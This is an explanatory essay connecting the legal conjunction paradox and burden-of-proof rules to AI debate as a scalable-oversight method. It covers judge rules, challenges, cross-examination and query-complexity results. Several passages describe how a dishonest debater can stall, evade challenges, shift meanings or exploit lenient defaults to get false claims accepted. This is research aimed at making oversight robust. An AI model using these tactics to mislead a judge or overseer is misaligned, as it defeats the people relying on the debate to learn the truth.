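Allen and Lively (2004), in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases*, trace the paradox to two widely accepted principles: trials should keep errors down, but the standard jury instruction applies the burden of proof to each element. A verdict for the plaintiff is wrong if the jury is mistaken about any one element. In the negligence example, a jury that went element by element would find for plaintiffs whose claims had a 78% chance of being false.

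Cohen responded by replacing ordinary probability with a different system, which he called inductive probability. *Cohen on inductive probability and the law of evidence* (1987) replies that mathematical probability and the law are largely compatible after all. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* proposes another solution based on fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth. Under this approach, a conjunction is as likely as its least likely element, so three elements at 60% give a claim at 60%. But if the percentages describe how often such elements turn out to be true, and the elements are independent, this rule doesn't change how often the verdict is wrong. It would also give the claim about the 20 doors a 95% probability, when that claim is true only 36% of the time.

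Schwartz and Sober have a simpler solution to the paradox, which arises only if proving each element is enough to win. They argue that in most jurisdictions, jury instructions make proving each element necessary but not sufficient, so the plaintiff must also prove the claim as a whole. They credit this point to law professor Dale Nance, who made it in 1986. Their solution removes the contradiction, but the plaintiff in the negligence example still loses.

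Schwartz and Sober add that elements are usually related, which makes the whole claim more likely than it would be if you just multiplied their separate probabilities. The probability that two elements are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If each element has a probability of 60%, but the second has a probability of 90% when the first is true, the probability of both is 54% instead of 36%, which is enough for the plaintiff to win.

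Which facts the plaintiff must prove is also partly a choice. *My Muddled Musings about L.J. Cohen's Conjunction Paradox* (2010) points out that the law could treat some elements of a claim as affirmative defenses, which the defendant usually has to prove. The plaintiff would then have a shorter conjunction to prove. Unlike rewording the question, this changes who loses when the evidence leaves the jury unsure, so it can help plaintiffs with false claims as well as those with true ones.

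The conjunction paradox is different from a shortage of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists it separately from puzzles about naked statistical evidence, in which the probability is high but a verdict still seems unjustified. For example, a bus injures somebody, and the only evidence against a company is that it runs most of the buses in town. In the conjunction paradox, the overall probability is low even though there may be plenty of evidence for every element. In the feature debate about the ten doors, the honest debater has conclusive evidence but only three turns, which are too few to present it. Seven more turns would solve that problem, but they would not help a plaintiff who has already presented all the evidence and has three independent elements that are each 60% likely.

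## What can the judge do to rebalance the debate?

In the debate about the ten fire doors, the opponent had seen every door but talked about the lobby carpet instead of showing a locked one. A judge who asks why can conclude that none is locked. The judge's belief that all ten are unlocked should then rise from 0.8% to 100%, even though seven are still hidden.

Only the judge's interpretation of the debaters' moves has changed. A designer can also give the two sides different numbers of turns, choose which side wins when the evidence runs out, or let the judge decline to give a verdict.

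### Reading the opponent's silence

Economists studied this kind of inference long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the highest price. Buyers can then conclude that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. Buyers end up taking silence to mean that the box is empty and "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

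Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, a response Milgrom calls extreme skepticism. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* calls this the unravelling result, and notes that it requires antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

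Unravelling also requires disclosure to take little time or effort. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would like to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, but would first have to teach the patient four years of medicine. An honest debater who has three turns to show that ten doors are unlocked has the same difficulty. A judge who applied extreme skepticism to that debater would wrongly conclude that at least one of the seven hidden doors is locked. The opponent also had three turns, and would have needed only one to show a locked door. The judge should therefore count missing evidence against a debater only if the debater had enough turns to present it.

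Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied decision-makers who hear from several self-interested speakers, each able to prove only some of what they know. They looked for rules that would let a decision-maker reach full and correct conclusions while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. Speakers with conflicting preferences need surprisingly little proof, because one of them always has a reason to correct a mistaken inference. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe the resulting behavior as believing a certain party unless somebody refutes that party's claim. In the building example, the judge would believe "all ten doors are unlocked" until the opponent showed a locked one.

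A judge who draws conclusions from a debater's silence can settle more questions in the same number of turns. With a naive judge, a yes-or-no feature debate is sure to be truth-promoting if both sides' certificates fit into N turns. If the judge also considers silence, it is enough that one side's certificates always fit, because the other side must be right when that side doesn't present one. One turn each is then enough to settle whether all nine pixels of a picture are dark. Three turns each are still too few to settle every case of whether more than half are dark, because each side may need five. Considering silence doesn't help with the lamp and its ten switches either, because neither side has a short proof.

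The debaters have to know in advance that the judge will read silence this way. Suppose that after seeing the honest debater's three doors, a naive judge puts the probability that every door is unlocked at 0.8%. An opponent who then shows a locked door lowers that to zero but raises its own reward by only 0.016, on a scale from −1 to 1. A debater trained on such small rewards might never learn to look for locked doors. With a judge who treats silence as evidence that no door is locked, showing a locked door raises the opponent's reward from −1 to 1. If a designer trained debaters with a naive judge and then switched to one who reads silence, that judge might accept false conjunctions because the opponent had never learned to object.

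### What if the opponent missed something?

So far the opponent has known everything. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as a natural extension of their model, and for such debaters silence is weaker evidence. Suppose that when at least one hidden door is locked, the opponent finds one with probability d and always shows it. Let p be the judge's belief that all the doors are unlocked, before taking the silence into account. The opponent stays silent whenever all the doors are unlocked, and in a fraction 1 − d of the other cases, so the judge's belief after silence is

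p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Silence multiplies the odds that the conjunction is true by 1/(1 − d). The table shows this effect for the ten doors after three turns, when p is 1/128, and for the building with 20 doors, each unlocked with probability 0.95, after five turns, when p is 46%.

| Chance that the opponent finds a locked door (d) | Belief after silence, ten doors | Belief after silence, 20 doors |
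| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 89% | 99.9% |

With the ten doors, silence from an opponent who finds 90% of locked doors raises the judge's confidence in the conjunction about as much as seeing three more unlocked doors. For silence to bring that confidence to 50%, the opponent could miss at most one locked door in 127. With the 20 doors, silence from the same opponent raises the judge's confidence from 46% to 90%, because the conjunction was already fairly likely.

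The probability d is the chance of finding at least one locked door, which is higher when several are locked. In the building with ten doors, about half of the seven hidden ones are locked on average. An opponent that notices each locked door with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, and its silence would raise the judge's belief to 51%. But a competent AI agent's work may contain just one bad step, and then d is no higher than the chance of noticing that step.

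The table also assumes that the debater arguing "yes" couldn't choose which doors to show. If that debater can choose, three unlocked doors are very weak evidence, because 968 of the 1,024 possible buildings have at least three. A judge who takes this into account gives the conjunction a probability of 1/968, barely above the initial 1/1,024. The opponent's silence with d = 0.99 then raises the judge's belief to only 9%, compared with 44% in the table. The judge therefore has to consider how both debaters choose their evidence.

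One solution is for the judge to fix the order of the evidence in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a speaker has several equally informative signals but may present only one. The best rule is to number the signals and treat a speaker who presents signal 4 as admitting that signals 1, 2 and 3 were unfavorable. Similarly, the judge could announce that the "yes" side must show the doors in order, starting with door 1, and that skipping a door counts as admitting that it is locked. Three unlocked doors would then justify the full 1/128. The designer needs a list of the conjuncts before the debate and must keep the debaters from influencing the order, because a dishonest debater would put the locked doors last.

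### Which side's silence counts for more?

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify the evidence that the two parties submit but not how much they know. If either party submits nothing, it may be hiding bad news or may have no news, so the unravelling argument fails. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium in which each party reports only the evidence that favors its side. Shin works out how the arbitrator's decision rule should change as the parties' information changes.

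When neither side proves its case, the judge should rule against the better-informed side, because that side would probably have been able to prove its case if it were right. Suppose a builder and a customer disagree about whether the builder finished a job, and the arbitrator starts at even odds. A builder who did finish would have proof 90% of the time, and a customer whose job was left unfinished would have proof 50% of the time. If neither produces any, the odds that the builder finished are 0.1 to 0.5, or a probability of 17%, so the arbitrator should rule against the builder.

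In the debate about the ten doors, the turn limit can keep a debater from proving a true answer, just as ignorance can. The "yes" side can't prove its answer in three turns however much it knows, so the judge can't infer anything from its failure to do so. The judge should put the burden on the opponent, who could have proved "no" in one turn if that were the right answer. For each debater, the judge should consider how likely it would have been to produce a proof if it were right, which depends on both what it knows and how many turns the proof takes.

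Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that adversarial hearings are worthwhile because the arbitrator can choose which side bears the burden of proof. An arbitrator who hears two opposing parties does strictly better than one who investigates alone, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the two parties. This is because the arbitrator in an adversarial hearing can learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive. A naive judge in a feature debate gives up this advantage.

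To treat the opponent's silence as evidence, the designer needs an estimate of d, the chance that the opponent finds a flaw if there is one. The designer can plant known errors in sound work and count how many the opponent finds, but this may overestimate d because a dishonest debater gains most from claims whose flaws the opponent is likely to overlook. Suppose the opponent finds 99% of planted errors but only 90% of the ones that a dishonest debater relies on. A judge who initially gave the conjunction a probability of 1/128 and used the 99% figure would raise that probability to 44% after the opponent's silence, when it should be 7%. If neither debater can find the flaw, d is zero and silence is no evidence for the conjunction.

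### Giving the two sides different budgets

A designer who doesn't want to rely on silence can give each side as many turns as its proof requires. For the ten doors, the debater who answers "yes" gets ten turns and the debater who answers "no" gets one. The judge then sees at most 11 features, compared with 20 if both debaters had ten turns. For any claim that at least t of K features hold, the judge needs to see at most K + 1 features.

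Unequal budgets also protect the judge from a careless opponent. If door 7 is locked and the opponent fails to notice, the "yes" side still can't show ten unlocked doors. The judge's belief then ends at 50% at most, whereas a judge who relied on the opponent's silence might have accepted the claim. This protection makes debates longer. A claim about 1,000 doors takes 1,000 turns to prove, however the designer divides them. If the judge will look at only six features in the debate about the ten doors, giving five to the "yes" side and one to the opponent raises the judge's final belief only from 1/128 to 1/32, or about 3%.

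Before the debate starts, the designer has to know how long each side's proof is. This is easy for numbered doors but hard for "this code has no bug", where the number of cases depends on how the code works. Giving the "yes" side too few turns brings back the old imbalance, while spare turns give a dishonest debater more chances to stall.

Extra turns are also an unfair advantage if the question isn't a conjunction. In the used car example, suppose each side has five facts that each double the odds in its favor. The evidence balances, so the right answer is 50%. If the debaters present one fact per turn, and one gets five turns while the other gets one, a naive judge ends at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, in favor of the debater with more turns. A dishonest debater therefore has a reason to present its case as a long conjunction, so the designer shouldn't let the debaters decide how many turns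 they need.

### Changing what happens when nobody proves anything

A default is the answer that wins if neither side proves its case. A naive judge who must choose between "yes" and "no" implicitly defaults to "no", because a long conjunction usually starts far below 50%. In the building with 20 doors, this default made the judge wrong in 36% of worlds, because five unlocked doors raised the judge's belief only to 46%. If the judge accepts "yes" at 40%, the same evidence is enough for "yes" to win.

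This small change removes every error if the opponent is perfectly informed, since "no" still wins whenever a door is locked. But a fallible opponent may miss every locked door, and the judge then accepts a false claim, because any dishonest debater in this building can almost certainly find five unlocked doors to show. At least one door is locked in 64% of worlds, so if d is 0.9, the judge wrongly accepts the claim in 6% of all worlds, compared with wrongly rejecting it in 36% before the change. If d is 0.5, the error rate is 32%, which is only slightly better. If d is below about 0.44, the judge makes more errors than before.

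The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting a claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the judge should accept a claim only when more than 90% confident that it is true. A developer asking whether an AI agent's code is safe to run might set the threshold higher still, even though this means rejecting a lot of safe code.

The same default can work very badly when the conjunction is unlikely. Suppose each of the building's ten doors is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, d is again 0.9, and the judge accepts "yes" unless the opponent shows a locked door. Out of 1,024 possible buildings, the judge rightly accepts the claim in one and wrongly accepts it in about 102. A judge who always said "no" would be wrong in only one.

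Defaults affect which claims debaters make, as well as how often the judge is right about a given set of claims. If "every step is sound" wins unless the opponent objects, an AI agent risks less by making that claim about sloppy work. The share of such claims that are true may then fall, and a default that made sense when 36% of them were true may no longer do so. The designer would have to keep checking a sample of accepted claims in some other way.

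A default can also reward the side that doesn't have to build a case. In Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, people debate alternatives that each have arguments for and against them, and the arguments against have more influence on the outcome. Some objections decide the debate in favor of the status quo over a comprehensive reform, even though they apply to both. A designer who makes "no change" the default should expect debaters on that side to rely on objections, including ones that count equally against their own answer.

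### Moving the burden during the debate

Courts have a more flexible tool in the burden of production, the duty to put forward enough evidence to keep an issue in the case. Lawyers distinguish it from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the jury remains unsure. The burden of production can pass from one party to the other during a case. In American employment discrimination law, for example, a rejected applicant can begin by showing that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer turned them down and kept looking for applicants. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the rejection. If it offers none, the applicant wins; otherwise, the applicant must persuade the court that the reason is a pretext.

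A judge of AI debates could work in a similar way. The "yes" side would have to show three unlocked doors, after which the opponent would have to show a locked one or lose. This should filter out some false claims, but how many depends on who picks the doors. Across the same 1,024 possible buildings, if the opponent finds a locked door 90% of the time and the "yes" side has to show nothing, the judge wrongly accepts about 102 claims. If the "yes" side may show any three doors, that number falls only to about 97. If it has to show doors 1, 2 and 3, only 128 buildings pass, and the judge wrongly accepts about 13. The rule still does badly when only one claim in 1,024 is true, but the judge wrongly accepts about an eighth as many claims as with no filter.

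The designer must decide in advance how much evidence is enough to shift the burden. If the amount is too small, a dishonest debater can shift the burden with little effort and make the opponent do all the work. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses Gaskins's similar complaint about public argument. He describes the legal burden of proof as a decision rule for drawing inferences from a lack of knowledge, and claims that skillful advocates use it to direct arguments from ignorance against each other, of the form "I am right because you can't prove me wrong". Such an argument is only as good as the opponent's chance of finding a flaw if there were one.

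### Leaving the question open

The judge may also refuse to decide. Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, described a version of this with human judges in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023). Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, and the judge's stated confidence determines their rewards. The judge moves away from 50-50 with high confidence only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for one answer. If the case has gaps, the judge can stay at 50-50 even when one debater was clearer and more cooperative and responded to every point. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges do give are right.

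In the ten-door example, this rule leaves the judge undecided instead of wrong. The honest debater can't present a full case in three turns, so the judge stays at 50-50. With answers of 1 and 0, both debaters then get a payoff of zero, which is much better for the honest debater than −0.98. If a door is locked, the opponent shows it and the judge decides "no". The judge doesn't have to estimate how good the opponent is at finding flaws, but can't accept a true conjunction that is too long to prove.

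The rule only works if the judge considers whether a debater has made a full case, not just how confident the judge feels. Before anyone speaks, a judge who thinks each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked is 99.9% sure that at least one is locked. If the judge abstained only when less than 95% confident, "no" would win immediately. The designer must therefore specify what counts as a full case for each answer.

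Abstention does little to encourage true answers to long conjunctions. When all ten doors are unlocked, a debater gets zero whether it says so or denies it, so it no longer loses by telling the truth but doesn't gain anything either. A user might notice that false conjunctions always get a "no" and start treating every undecided debate as a "yes". That would again treat the opponent's silence as evidence that the conjunction is true, and it would fail whenever the opponent had missed a flaw.

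A dishonest debater who is about to lose can try to confuse the debate enough to get a draw. This won't work when the judge can check the disputed fact, such as whether a door is locked, but many real arguments leave room for new doubts. The judge could penalize both debaters for an undecided debate, but Kovařík and Carey warn that this can give them a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy, because the game is no longer zero-sum. They also mention letting the judge throw out suspicious debates, but if there is no penalty when that happens, a debater who expects to lose has a reason to behave suspiciously. Another option they mention is a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, though it might be even harder to judge than the first.

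Bowman keeps the opposing debater, even though a judge who demanded complete proof would in theory not need one, because human judges make mistakes and an opponent can point out a gap that the judge overlooked. Even with the safeguards, judges in a test with human debaters confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman acknowledges that the approach fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, or if the proof has to list an exponential number of cases.

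### When neither side can finish its proof

Drawing conclusions from a debater's silence works less well for majority questions than for conjunctions, because both sides may need several facts. Glazer and Rubinstein studied a small case in which a listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five independent facts each support one outcome or the other, and the right choice is the outcome that at least three facts support. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener can hear only two arguments in total, each showing that one fact supports the speaker's side.

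Each of the five facts can favor either side, so there are 32 possible cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the fewest mistakes. Suppose only one debater speaks, and wins by presenting any two favorable facts. The listener then makes a mistake in all ten cases where the speaker has exactly two and should lose. The listener can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring both facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three or more favorable facts must have at least two in one group, so a speaker who is right can always win. The listener now makes only four mistakes, one for each pair within a group.

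| Who speaks | A best rule | Mistakes in 32 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One debater, who presents two facts | The speaker wins with two facts from 1, 2 and 3, or with 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters at once, with one fact each | With the facts in a circle, debater 2 wins only with a neighbor of debater 1's fact | 5 (expected) |
| One debater, and then the other, with one fact each | Debater 2 wins only with a reply from a list for debater 1's fact | 3 |

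Under the rule with three mistakes, only fact 2 counts as an answer to fact 1. Facts 3 and 5 answer fact 2, fact 4 answers fact 3, facts 2 and 5 answer fact 4, and facts 1 and 4 answer fact 5. If debater 1 presents fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3, debater 1 wins, even though each has presented one fact and the facts have equal weight. The listener treats debater 2's failure to present fact 2 as an admission that fact 2 supports debater 1, and so learns about three facts after hearing only two.

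Oddly, facts 1 and 3 don't answer each other under this rule, so if debater 1 presents either one and debater 2 responds with the other, debater 1 wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule in their model has such a pair. They also found signs that people argue this way. They asked students to imagine debating whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who has shown that it got worse in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students thought that Manila was the best counterexample, while no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The cities' locations are irrelevant to the question, but a debater who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to concede that Manila wouldn't support their case.

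Before the listener can use such a rule, somebody has to list all the relevant facts, confirm that they are independent and equally important, and tell both debaters which replies count. Even then, a dishonest debater can win. If only facts 1 and 2 support debater 1, it can open with fact 1 and win, because debater 2 has facts 3, 4 and 5 but not the required reply. An honest debater 1 with facts 1, 3 and 5 loses whichever fact it presents.

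A simpler rule can lose the benefit of having a second debater. Suppose the listener may distinguish only between cities in the Far East and cities elsewhere, and requires each reply to come from the same group as the city it answers. The listener then makes seven mistakes in a sequential debate, but only four when a single speaker must present two cities from the same group. The listener also needs to announce the rule. Otherwise, the debaters and the listener could settle into a natural pattern in which debater 1 always presents the first fact in its favor and debater 2 presents the next fact in its own favor, and the listener would be wrong in seven cases.

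All of these rules require a debater to prove whatever it says. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the listener could avoid all mistakes by dropping this requirement. Debater 1 would claim, without proof, that three particular facts are in its favor, and debater 2 would win only by showing that one of them is not. Debater 1 can always do this safely if it has three favorable facts, but otherwise it has to include a false claim. The listener needs to check only one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein left this rule out of their main analysis because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate when debaters can only present evidence.

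## Does letting debaters challenge each other's claims remove the imbalance?

In a feature debate, a debater who wants to prove that all ten fire doors are unlocked must show the judge all ten. Under the last of Glazer and Rubinstein's rules, the debater could instead assert that they are all unlocked. The opponent would then have to name a door that is supposedly locked, and the judge would check it. If all the doors are unlocked, any door the opponent names will open, and the opponent loses. If door 7 is locked, the opponent can name it and win. The judge inspects only one door in either case, however many doors the building has.

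In a challenge, a debater picks out one part of the opponent's claim and demands that the opponent defend it. A debater who talks about the lobby carpet instead has made no challenge and loses under the rules, so the judge doesn't have to decide what the lack of a challenge implies about the claim.

Challenges shorten other long proofs too, because a certificate is a conjunction of claims about single features. In a feature debate, proving that a road network leaves some of 20 towns cut off can take 100 features, one for each missing road. With challenges, the debater divides the towns into two groups and claims that no road connects them. To refute this, the opponent has to name a road that does. Similarly, to prove that most of nine pixels are dark, a debater lists five dark ones, and the opponent has to name a listed pixel that is light.

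### Claims that commit a debater

Kovařík and Carey left such claims out of feature debate, but list them first among the changes they expect to improve it. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. The first debater claims that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The second replies that it is a collar on an otherwise white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts their own answer or an earlier statement, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check. The second debater might say that a certain pixel is white, which it couldn't be if it were part of a brown ear. If the first insists that it is brown, the judge inspects that pixel to decide who won.

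The judge in a feature debate can also check one feature, but uses this power only to deter lies about features. Here the check decides the debate, because the first debater has made a claim about the whole patch and a single white pixel refutes it. This works only if the first debater cannot change the claim afterward. Otherwise, the debater could respond to a white pixel by saying that the ear is somewhere else.

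The designer therefore needs rules for how each new statement changes what the debaters are committed to. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling the connections as a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts in which each fact affects the probability of others. Whether the animal is a dog affects whether the patch is an ear, which affects the color of the pixel. They warn that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation. A network also wouldn't be enough by itself, because debaters who could only announce the values of facts in it would still be presenting evidence and could still ignore each other.

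### Halving the disagreement

Debaters can use binary search to narrow their dispute to one door, with simpler questions than "which of these doors is locked?" A designer might object that this question is harder than the one the debate began with, since it covers every door at once. In a binary search, one debater claims that doors 1 to 10 are all unlocked. The opponent says that the locked door is among doors 1 to 5, the first debater maintains that those five are unlocked, and the opponent again picks a half. After at most four choices, they are arguing about a single door.

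Each extra choice doubles the number of doors the debaters can handle, so N choices are enough for up to 2ᴺ doors but no more. Ten choices cover 1,024 doors, and 20 cover more than a million. But the objection to naming a door directly is weak when the doors are numbered, because ten choices between the lower and upper half of the remaining doors are the same as a door number written in binary.

Halving is more useful when the first debater hasn't claimed anything about individual features. The hallway lamp, for example, is on when an odd number of its ten switches are up. If a debater wrongly claims that the lamp is on, the opponent can't refute this by pointing to a single switch. But the first debater can be made to say whether the number of up-switches is odd or even in each half of the row. The two statements have to fit the original claim, so if that claim is false, at least one of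 them is false too. The opponent picks a false one, the first debater splits that half the same way, and after at most four rounds the judge looks at one switch. In a feature debate with fewer than ten turns each, the judge would stay at 50%. Drawing conclusions from silence didn't help with this question either, so challenges do more here than shift the burden of proof.

Challenges also prevent stalling. When the dishonest debater says that the fire alarm failed a test, the honest debater can claim that an engineer has repaired it completely. The opponent must then say which part of the repair is missing: the new sensor, the wiring, the repeated test or the signature. The judge checks only that part, so the honest debater doesn't need the four turns a full proof would take. If the opponent has several such problems to raise, the honest debater can claim that every problem has a fix, and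 the opponent must choose one to dispute.

### One path through a very large tree

Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and their result depends on the same kind of exchange. One debater makes every "there is" choice, the other makes every "for every" choice, and the judge checks the statement that is left. With two options per turn, 20 turns allow more than a million different debates. The judge sees only one of them, but each debater could have steered it elsewhere on any of their own turns, so if both play as well as possible, the winner is the side that the full tree of possible debates supports.

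One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She also has to say how many of them are below 512. The true counts are 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half, so to reach 173 she has to give a wrong number for at least one half. Bob points to a half that is wrong, and Alice has to split it again. After ten splits, she is making a false claim about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test that number. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime takes only 100 splits.

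The method also works on long processes. To predict the state of a simulation after a billion steps, Alice gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by carrying it out. Arguments that seem to require reading from start to finish can often be split the same way, with the debater stating what the first half establishes and the opponent choosing which half to attack. Irving and colleagues note that this version works only for deterministic simulations. If a step involves chance, the same starting state can lead to different results, and the judge can't tell from one step whether Alice's version is wrong.

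Feature debate can't use a path in this way, because the naive judge's verdict is an average over whatever the debaters haven't revealed. After 20 revelations about a million doors, the judge knows about only 20 doors. In the PSPACE result, the designer can choose a judging rule that suits the problem, and debaters can make claims about things that neither of them reveals. The failure on conjunctions therefore comes from what feature debate allows debaters to say, and doesn't carry over to debate in general.

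### How much does the judge have to read?

In the PSPACE result, the judge still reads the whole debate, which can be long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how much of it the judge needs to read, since human attention is usually one of the most expensive parts of supervision. In the paper's model, the question is whether a function f of n input bits equals 0 or 1. Two debaters who both know the input take turns writing bits, one arguing that f is 0 and the other that f is 1. The judge may read any bits of the input or the debate, and may choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits the judge can read, in the worst case, under rules that let the honest debater force the right verdict. The length of the debate doesn't count toward this number.

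Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two upper limits that depend on the circuit used to compute f. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

The first limit is depth + 1, because the judge reads one choice for each gate on a single path through the circuit, and then one bit of the original input. The debaters start at the last gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so the debater who says that its output is 0 must point to an input that is 0. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, so the debater who says that its output is 1 must point to an input that is 1. The debaters follow the chosen wire back to the gate it comes from and repeat the process until they reach a bit of the original input.

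For a conjunction of n = 1,024 features, the circuit is a binary tree of AND gates with ten levels. At each level, only the debater who denies the conjunction has to choose between a gate's two inputs. The ten choices identify the feature that this debater says is false. The judge reads these ten bits and then the feature itself, 11 bits in all. In a feature debate, the honest debater would have to reveal all 1,024 features to be sure of convincing the judge that a true conjunction holds.

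Under any rules, the judge will sometimes have to read at least 11 bits. A judge who reads at most ten starts with one bit, then reads one of two depending on the first, then one of four, and so on. So at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 bits can affect the verdict, but the truth of the conjunction depends on 1,024. By the same reasoning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge has to read more than log₂ n of them.

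The first limit, which depends on depth, helps little when a circuit is long and thin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention circuits with depth n and size n². For n = 1,024, the first limit would be 1,025 bits, which is no better than reading the whole input. Their second limit is log₂(size) + 3, or 23 bits for the same circuit. Under the second limit, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number (20 bits), its claimed output and its two inputs. If the gate is right, the first debater wins, unless the opponent pointed to the last gate and its output contradicts the first debater's own answer.

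This second method also handles parity, with gates that output 1 when exactly one of their inputs is 1. Here is what the judge has to read under the better method for each question:

| Number of features | Features that one debater must be able to reveal in a feature debate | Bits read for "all of them hold" | Bits read for "an odd number hold" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 | 13 |
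| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 23 |

The debaters can take over the judge's own work in the same way. Suppose checking a debate's transcript would take a circuit of a million gates. One debater can carry out the check and write down every step, the other can point to a wrong step, and the judge again reads about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not on the question itself. The judge therefore needs to read very little to settle any question that an efficient debate can settle.

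It may be hard to find natural questions that need much more than the minimum number of bits. A proof that a problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, and improving it is a long-standing open problem.

These counts cover only the bits the judge looks up, and they don't predict how long a person would need. For a circuit of a million gates, one debater still has to write a million lines, and the judge has to know which gate each line describes. Claims about gates also have an exact meaning, so nobody can later dispute what "gate 613 outputs 1" meant. Debaters who argue in English can more easily reinterpret their earlier claims.

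### Pinning down what a claim means

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019. People stood in for the AI systems and debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In the first debates, which had few rules, the dishonest debater often evaded challenges. In one about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question, which used up time and moved the debate away from the weak point.

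The team responded by adding challenges to the rules. Each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and could object to the other's argument. The other debater could accept an objection or dispute it. If they disputed it, the next round was about that objection alone, and whoever won the last round won the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

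The debates became narrower, but the dishonest debater could now change what an earlier claim had meant. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the water level falls when a floating ice cube melts because "the volume of the ice shrinks when it melts". This is true of the whole cube, but only the part below the waterline pushes water aside. That part has the same volume as the melted ice, if we ignore the weight of the air. When the honest debater points out that the part above the waterline is irrelevant, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant only the submerged part. When the honest debater attacks that version, the dishonest debater can go back to the whole cube. A judge who has just met these concepts will struggle to notice the switch.

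Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for writing out a computation and having the opponent point to an error.) The honest debater could ask a copy from just after the claim about volume whether "the ice" includes the part above the waterline. That copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, and it can't consult the other copies. If it answers yes, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it answers no, the claim is false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote both to the judge. The dishonest debater therefore has to settle every detail of the argument in advance, and one of those details has to be wrong.

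A developer can make such a copy of an AI debater by running the same model on the transcript up to that point. People can't be copied, so the team approximated this, for example by having two people play each side. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so the questioning itself takes none of the judge's time. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show.

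In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Such a proof is too long to write out in a debate, but a debater can claim to have one, and the opponent can ask separate copies of that debater what particular lines contain. If the copies aren't answering from a single proof, they will eventually contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues offer only their impression that cross-examination helps in practice.

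### When the parts are hard to check

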